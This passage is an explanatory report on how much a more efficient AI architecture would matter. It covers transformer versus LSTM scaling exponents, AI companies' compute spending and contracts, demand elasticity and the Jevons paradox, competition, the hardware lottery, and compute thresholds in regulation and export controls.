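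The transformer's advantage grows with scale because of its higher exponent. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, their figure for the training compute of a notable model in 2023. At that scale, they attribute a 352-fold efficiency gain to the switch from LSTMs to early transformers, a 3.7-fold gain to a better balance between parameters and data, and a 2.6-fold gain to everything else they counted. The total is about 3,360-fold, and the switch to transformers accounts for 72% of it on a logarithmic scale. An earlier study estimated a 22,000-fold total gain between 2012 and 2023, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained.

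These numbers are very uncertain because the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, which Epoch AI also criticises. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total could range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs, so better training settings might narrow the gap. The experiments also used texts of only 128 tokens and did not test the effects of better data.

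The LSTM result also isn't evidence against modern recurrent designs. A standard LSTM lacks both the delta rule and the matrix memory of linear attention, and Gundlach and colleagues did not test state-space models or hybrids.

The switch to transformers does not explain why prices have fallen since 2023, because transformers were already standard by then. The choice of baseline can also make progress look much faster than it is. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers appears to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, because the transformers' advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. Compared with an ordinary transformer, the same series is twice as efficient at every size, so it shows no annual improvement.

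### Constant gains and better exponents

Some improvements reduce the compute needed by the same factor at every scale, so their compute-equivalent gain is constant, while improvements to the scaling exponent produce a gain that grows with scale.

Suppose two designs have the same loss at 10¹⁸ FLOPs and the same unavoidable loss E, but the older one has an exponent of 0.050 and the newer one 0.055. They match again when

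(C_old ÷ 10¹⁸)^0.050 = (C_new ÷ 10¹⁸)^0.055.

The older design therefore needs (C_new ÷ 10¹⁸)^0.1 times as much compute as the newer one. The table compares this with a constant twofold gain:

| Compute for the newer design | Constant gain | Gain from the better exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ FLOPs | 2 | 1 |
| 10²⁰ FLOPs | 2 | 1.6 |
| 10²² FLOPs | 2 | 2.5 |
| 10²⁴ FLOPs | 2 | 4.0 |
| 10²⁶ FLOPs | 2 | 6.3 |

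A design with a better exponent can look worse in small tests. If the newer design needed twice as much compute as the older one at 10¹⁸ FLOPs, it would not match the older one's efficiency until about 10²¹. Developers who tested it only on small models would probably reject it.

Small differences in the exponent matter at this scale. Gundlach and colleagues treat their exponents for the older transformer (0.089) and the newer one (0.093) as practically equal. If the difference were real and lasted, the newer transformer's advantage would grow 2.3-fold between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁶ FLOPs.

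### Has any alternative shown a better exponent?

The published tests of linear attention, state-space models and hybrids described in earlier sections do not establish that these designs have a better scaling exponent. Kimi Linear's compute-equivalent gain of 1.16 comes from models with 0.65 to 1.7 billion active parameters. If training data grew in proportion to parameters, their compute covered only about a sevenfold range. Over that range, the ratio of two designs' reducible losses would change by only 1% if their exponents were 0.050 and 0.055, and slightly better training settings could have a similar effect. Kimi K3's larger gain also includes the effects of better data and training methods.

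If Pathway's models scale like transformers, as the company says, their scaling exponent is no better. MiniMax's experience with multi-hop reasoning suggests that some hybrids get worse relative to transformers as they grow. Gundlach and colleagues cite several studies in which changing the architecture hardly affected the exponent, and theoretical work that attributes the exponent mainly to the data. The LSTM is an important exception, but architectures that improve the exponent seem to be rare.

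A convincing test would train a transformer and its rival at five or more compute budgets between 10¹⁹ and 10²³ FLOPs. Over this 10,000-fold range, the exponents in the example would change the ratio of reducible losses by about 4.5%. Both designs would need the same data and tokenizer, separately tuned training settings, and several runs at each of the smaller budgets. The researchers should also predict the results of the largest runs before starting them, to check that the fitted curves hold.

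A well-funded laboratory could afford such a test. At 40% of an H100's peak speed, a run of 10²³ FLOPs takes about 69,000 chip-hours, which costs roughly $210,000 at $3 per hour. Tuning and smaller runs would add to that cost. The researchers would also have to measure recall and reasoning on long texts, because a model can have a good average loss and still have poor recall.

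## What would a much cheaper architecture change for frontier AI companies?

If a new architecture passed such a test and made models ten times cheaper to train and run, a leading AI company's total costs would probably fall by only about half, because it also pays for staff, marketing and sales commissions. Anthropic has also signed large computing contracts that it mostly cannot cancel. The wider effects would depend on how much more AI people used at lower prices and how quickly competitors copied the design.

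### Where the money goes

The most detailed recent figures come from Anthropic, which filed in 2026 to go public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company's computing costs were $8.95 billion in the first half of the year. Of that, $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers and at most $0.64 billion to serving free users. The remaining $5.93 billion or more went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

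Computing makes up about half of Anthropic's costs. In the second quarter, the company had revenue of $11.6 billion and an operating profit of $974 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, so it spent about $10.6 billion in total. It brought in $2.08 of revenue for every dollar it spent on computing, so computing cost about $5.6 billion. In the first half of the year, Anthropic spent 19% of its revenue on partner fees and marketing, more than the 15% it spent on serving customers.

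OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025. ProPakistani's *OpenAI Suffered 8x More Losses in 2025* (2026) lists $19.2 billion for research and development (R&D), $7.5 billion for the cost of revenue (mainly running the models for customers), $5.7 billion for sales and marketing, and $1.6 billion for administration. R&D accounted for 56% of the total, down from 63% in 2024, by the audited figures in Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. These categories mix computing with salaries. Epoch AI separates the two as far as possible for three other sets of accounts:

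| Share of operating costs | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D computing | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Inference | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff and everything else | 30% | 43% | 38% |

The figures in the Anthropic column come from press reports published before the company's filing. MiniMax and Z.ai, which develops the GLM models, published their accounts when they went public.

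AI companies spend only a small part of their R&D computing budgets on final training runs, which produce the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the cost of these runs from published models and typical chip rental prices. The runs accounted for about 10% of R&D computing spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released.

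### A tenfold saving on part of the budget

The rule for partial savings from new chips also applies to a company's budget. If a design makes a fraction *f* of costs *k* times cheaper, the total falls to

(1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*

of what it was. Take a design that makes only final training runs ten times cheaper. If Anthropic's split resembles that of the other three companies, final runs account for roughly 4% to 8% of its total costs. With *f* = 0.05 and *k* = 10, the total falls to 0.95 + 0.005 = 0.955, a saving of 4.5%.

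If all computing, including experiments and inference, became ten times cheaper, the total with *f* = 0.53 would fall to 0.47 + 0.053 = 0.523, a saving of 48%. The saving would be 53% if computing were free.

Most of the designs in earlier sections would save less than this, because they mainly reduce the cost of processing long texts. They could still be very valuable to a company whose customers run coding agents all day. Headlines about the cost of "training a model" usually refer to the final run, and cutting that cost would save little.

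### Contracts that outlast a design

Anthropic's amended filing discloses about $895 billion in spending commitments, almost all for computing power, equipment leases and data centres. About $70 billion is due within 12 months. The company had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026.

Most of Anthropic's large contracts are hard to leave. Tom's Hardware lists at least $114.5 billion for Google and at least $110 billion for Amazon, both with minimum payments that Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the chips. The $161 billion of equipment leases with Broadcom allow no exit except on default. By contrast, either side can end the SpaceXAI contract, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice from early 2027. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites a Reuters report on an earlier plan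 to spend $518 billion, about 80% of which was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

A cheaper architecture would therefore do little to reduce Anthropic's computing bill at first. The company books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so the change would let it do more with chips it already has to pay for. Anthropic says that customers have consistently wanted more computing than it could supply, and in the third quarter it bought $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity. It could probably cut those purchases quickly.

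### The rebound effect

The rebound effect is the extra use that follows when something becomes cheaper. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) cites a survey that divides it into direct, indirect and economy-wide types. With AI, customers might run more agents (direct), spend the money they save on other things that need energy (indirect), or reorganise whole industries around cheap AI (economy-wide).

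The direct effect depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity ε stays constant, a *k*-fold fall in price multiplies use by *k*^ε and spending by *k*^(ε − 1). For a tenfold fall and an elasticity of 1.3, use rises by a factor of 10^1.3, or about 20. Each unit costs a tenth as much, so spending doubles. If the energy per unit also falls tenfold, energy use doubles too.

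| Price elasticity | Use after a tenfold fall | Spending and energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 0.32 times |
| 0.8 | 6.3 times | 0.63 times |
| 1.0 | 10 times | unchanged |
| 1.1 | 12.6 times | 1.26 times |
| 1.3 | 20 times | 2 times |

When elasticity is above 1, greater efficiency increases the total use of a resource. This is called the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who described it for coal in the 19th century.

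The table assumes that companies pass the whole saving on to customers. If cost and energy per unit of use fell tenfold but the price fell only fivefold, then with an elasticity of 1.3, use would rise about eightfold and total energy use would fall by 19%.

They might pass on much less than that. Anthropic spends 15 cents of each dollar it earns on serving, so making serving ten times cheaper would save about 13 cents. If Anthropic lowered its prices by 13%, use would rise by only 20% at the same elasticity, and the energy needed for serving would fall by 88%. A tenfold price cut would require competition strong enough to remove most of the margin that now pays for research. Anthropic might also use the spare chips for research, in which case its total energy use would hardly fall.

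### How strongly does demand respond to price?

No study has measured how the whole AI market responds to a lasting tenfold price cut. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* compiles estimates of the price elasticity of demand for ordinary rented cloud computers, which range from about 0.5 to 1.2. The highest comes from Amazon's early cloud service in 2013, and most of the more recent ones are below 1.

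For AI itself, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found an elasticity of 1.11 using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. Several companies often serve the same open-weight model at different prices, and the paper compared their daily sales while controlling for differences between models, dates and providers.

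That figure is higher than the elasticity of the whole market, because much of the response is customers switching between sellers of the same model. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper providers automatically. Demirer and colleagues therefore conclude that the Jevons paradox is unlikely in the short run. They draw no conclusion about the long run, since firms may need years to decide where to use AI.

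A sale in summer 2026 had larger effects. From July 27 to August 14, OpenRouter's customers got discounts on two OpenAI models, which within days reached 60% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 90% for GPT-5.6 Luna. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna, while use of the undiscounted Sol model rose by 11%. At the full discounts, the increases for Terra and Luna imply price elasticities of about 1.9 and 1.1, so customers spent more on both models.

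But about three quarters of the market share that Terra and Luna gained came from other companies' models. If every company had cut its prices together, as might happen after a new architecture spread, the two models would not have drawn those customers away from competitors. Average daily use of the two models was also 38% higher in the six days after the sale than during it, although the extra discount had ended, so adoption was evidently still growing for reasons other than price.

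Over longer periods, demand for computing has grown alongside efficiency. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work, yet companies still bought far more computing. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes falling prices and rising use as consistent with a Jevons-like rebound, because cheaper tokens make new kinds of work worthwhile. The same pattern is also consistent with customers wanting better models, so we can't infer the elasticity of demand from it.

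Customers may also use the saving to buy better models. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price paid per token on OpenRouter stayed fairly constant in 2025, even though the price of any given level of capability fell steeply. If a new design cut costs tenfold, companies might sell much larger models at today's prices. A long-run elasticity of 1.3 is possible, but it is an assumption.

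### Could newcomers catch up?

A cheaper design would reduce the capital a newcomer needs. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D computing in 2024, including about $500 million on final training runs. A follower that already knew a design ten times as efficient might repeat those runs for about $50 million. It would still need to run its own experiments, but fewer than a company exploring unfamiliar ideas. MiniMax's higher share of spending on final runs fits this account, but Z.ai's share does not, and Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

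Newcomers can also rent chips, since the largest laboratories don't control most of them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. And many customers don't need the best model. On OpenRouter, customers use much less capable models for translation than for programming.

Low prices alone have not won newcomers most of the market. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models of similar measured intelligence, but had only about 25% of OpenRouter's token volume in December 2025. Benchmarks may miss some differences in quality, and customers may care about reputation, privacy or support.

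The incumbents' main advantage is that they can use the same design on more chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that, at the end of 2025, OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.58 million and Anthropic 1.19 million. A newcomer with 50,000 H100s, which would cost about $1.3 billion a year at $3 per chip-hour, has one thirty-fifth of OpenAI's capacity. A design ten times as efficient would reduce the gap to 3.5-fold until OpenAI copied it. The gap would then return to 35-fold, though both companies would have more capable AI than before.

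If the design improved the scaling exponent, incumbents would gain even more from it because their training runs are larger. Newcomers therefore have a better chance of supplying a fixed level of capability cheaply than of staying ahead at the frontier.

### Bets on new designs

Investors are funding laboratories that expect today's approach to fall short. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, describes several of them. One is AMI Labs, founded by Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist. It is developing models that predict a compressed description of what will happen next, leaving out details such as individual pixels. A robot using an earlier model of this kind, Meta's V-JEPA 2, moved objects it had not seen before.

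AMI's approach could save money by learning from less experience rather than by making each token cheaper. It doesn't have to replace the transformer, since V-JEPA 2 is built from transformer layers. The article finds little hard evidence that scaling up current models will stop working soon, so companies like AMI may have to compete with models that keep improving.

Established companies are investing in architecture too. In June 2026, Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the original transformer paper, left Google for OpenAI, where he will lead research on AI architecture, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Hires Google AI Veteran Noam Shazeer After $2.7B Character.AI Deal*. Less than two years earlier, Google had brought him and part of his team back through a $2.7 billion deal with his start-up. Nvidia hired the team behind another start-up, Essential AI, including Ashish Vaswani, the transformer paper's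 first author, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026).

Shazeer's move suggests that OpenAI sees room for large gains, but not that it has found a successor to the transformer. He also helped develop mixture of experts, which makes transformers cheaper without replacing them. 凤凰网's commentary on the move, *Transformer之父离开谷歌，奥特曼等了他十年* (2026), points out that gains in small models may disappear in the largest training runs. That risk favours companies that can afford more than one full-scale test.

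### Publication and secrecy

How long an inventor keeps its advantage depends partly on whether it publishes. Google published the transformer in 2017, and its competitors built their businesses on it. Moonshot published Kimi Delta Attention and released K3's weights, so any company can study and adapt the design, including companies with more chips than Moonshot. In return, Moonshot gets outside help with software and more developers who know its models.

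Subquadratic and Pathway keep their central methods secret. This protects them for a while but makes it harder to convince customers and investors that the savings are real. Denain and Wu write that secrets also leak through publications, rumours, training on the outputs of leading models, and analysis of how those models behave. Just knowing that something is possible can help a competitor decide where to look. Researchers who change employers take their experience with them, even if they reveal no secrets.

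Training on a model's outputs can transfer its abilities but does not directly reveal its architecture, so a competitor might still pay more than the original developer to produce similar answers.

### The hardware lottery

A better design can also fail to catch on because it doesn't suit the available chips and software. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that research ideas often succeed because they fit existing hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. The main method for training neural networks was known in the 1980s, but large networks became practical only after researchers began running them on GPUs, chips developed for video games.

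Today's chips and software favour large matrix multiplications and standard attention. Suppose a new design needs a fifth as many operations as a transformer but uses only 10% of a chip's peak speed, whereas the transformer uses 40%. The fivefold saving in arithmetic shrinks to

5 × (10 ÷ 40) = 1.25.

This is why transformers could run faster than Gated DeltaNet on short texts, and why missing software contributed to MiniMax's return to full attention. It also favours modest changes, such as sparse attention and hybrids, over designs that need new chips.

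Large computing contracts strengthen the effect. Anthropic runs its models on four families of chips, from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so a new kind of layer needs fast programs for each of them. Some of its contracts last into the 2030s, and it would still owe the minimum payments if it moved work to a different kind of chip. The new chip would therefore have to be worth its full price, while the old ones would cost little more to keep using.

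AI could weaken the hardware lottery by writing the software that new architectures lack. OpenAI says that work on kernels, the small programs that carry out operations on a chip, helped cut the cost of serving GPT-5.6 by 20%. It expects faster improvements as its models work more autonomously. Faster programming would help designs that run poorly on GPUs because they lack good code, but not designs that need a different kind of circuit.

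### Could data centres become stranded?

A data centre is stranded if it can no longer earn enough to repay its cost. If price and computing per unit of use both fell tenfold, customers would need 63% as many chips as before at a price elasticity of demand of 0.8, and 32% as many at 0.5. They would need more chips than before if the elasticity were above 1.

Any surplus might not last long. OpenAI reports that its computing capacity, measured by electrical power, roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If demand otherwise kept growing at that rate, it would absorb the surplus in about five months if the elasticity were 0.8, or in just over a year if it were 0.5. If growth slowed at the same time, chips could become outdated before anyone needed them.

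A new architecture that runs on GPUs would keep existing chips useful. A switch to analog or oscillator chips could make GPUs hard to rent out, but data centre buildings and their power connections would keep much of their value.

The contracts determine who bears the loss. Google and Amazon would still receive Anthropic's minimum payments as long as Anthropic could afford them, while SpaceXAI could lose a customer at 90 days' notice. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver the full capacity. At its pace in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue would be about $68 billion a year, so the company is counting on growth. A price war would be dangerous for Anthropic if the price elasticity of demand were below 1, because its revenue would fall while its payments stayed the same.

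### Rules based on computing power

Some governments use computing power as a rough measure of how capable, and therefore how risky, a model may be. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents.

A design that needed a tenth as many FLOPs for the same capability would weaken this rule. A model that used to need 9 × 10²⁵ FLOPs would need only 9 × 10²⁴ and fall below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁴ would cover it, but also much weaker models with older designs. The Act lets the Commission update the threshold to reflect more efficient algorithms and hardware, and designate models that use less compute but that it considers equally capable.

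Cheaper chips don't change the number of FLOPs needed to train a model, so the threshold would cover the same models, but more developers could afford to cross it. At 40% of an H100's peak speed and $3 per hour, 10²⁵ FLOPs cost about $21 million. A design that only makes decoding cheaper hardly changes the computing needed for pretraining, but it lets users run more agents or longer reasoning with the same model. A training threshold does not measure this extra use.

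US export controls restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, largely based on the chips' processing performance. If the controls left a Chinese developer with a tenth of an American competitor's computing power, an architecture ten times more efficient would let it train a model as capable as the competitor's current one. But if the American company used the same architecture, it would still have ten times as much effective computing power. Efficient architectures therefore weaken controls meant to keep China below a fixed level of capability more than they weaken controls meant to preserve a lead.

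Designs that need less memory could also make limits on fast memory less effective. Rules based on operation counts would be hard to apply to some unconventional chips. A network of physical oscillators, for example, does not perform a countable series of multiplications and additions, so regulators would have to convert its work into an equivalent number of FLOPs or test what the resulting model can do.
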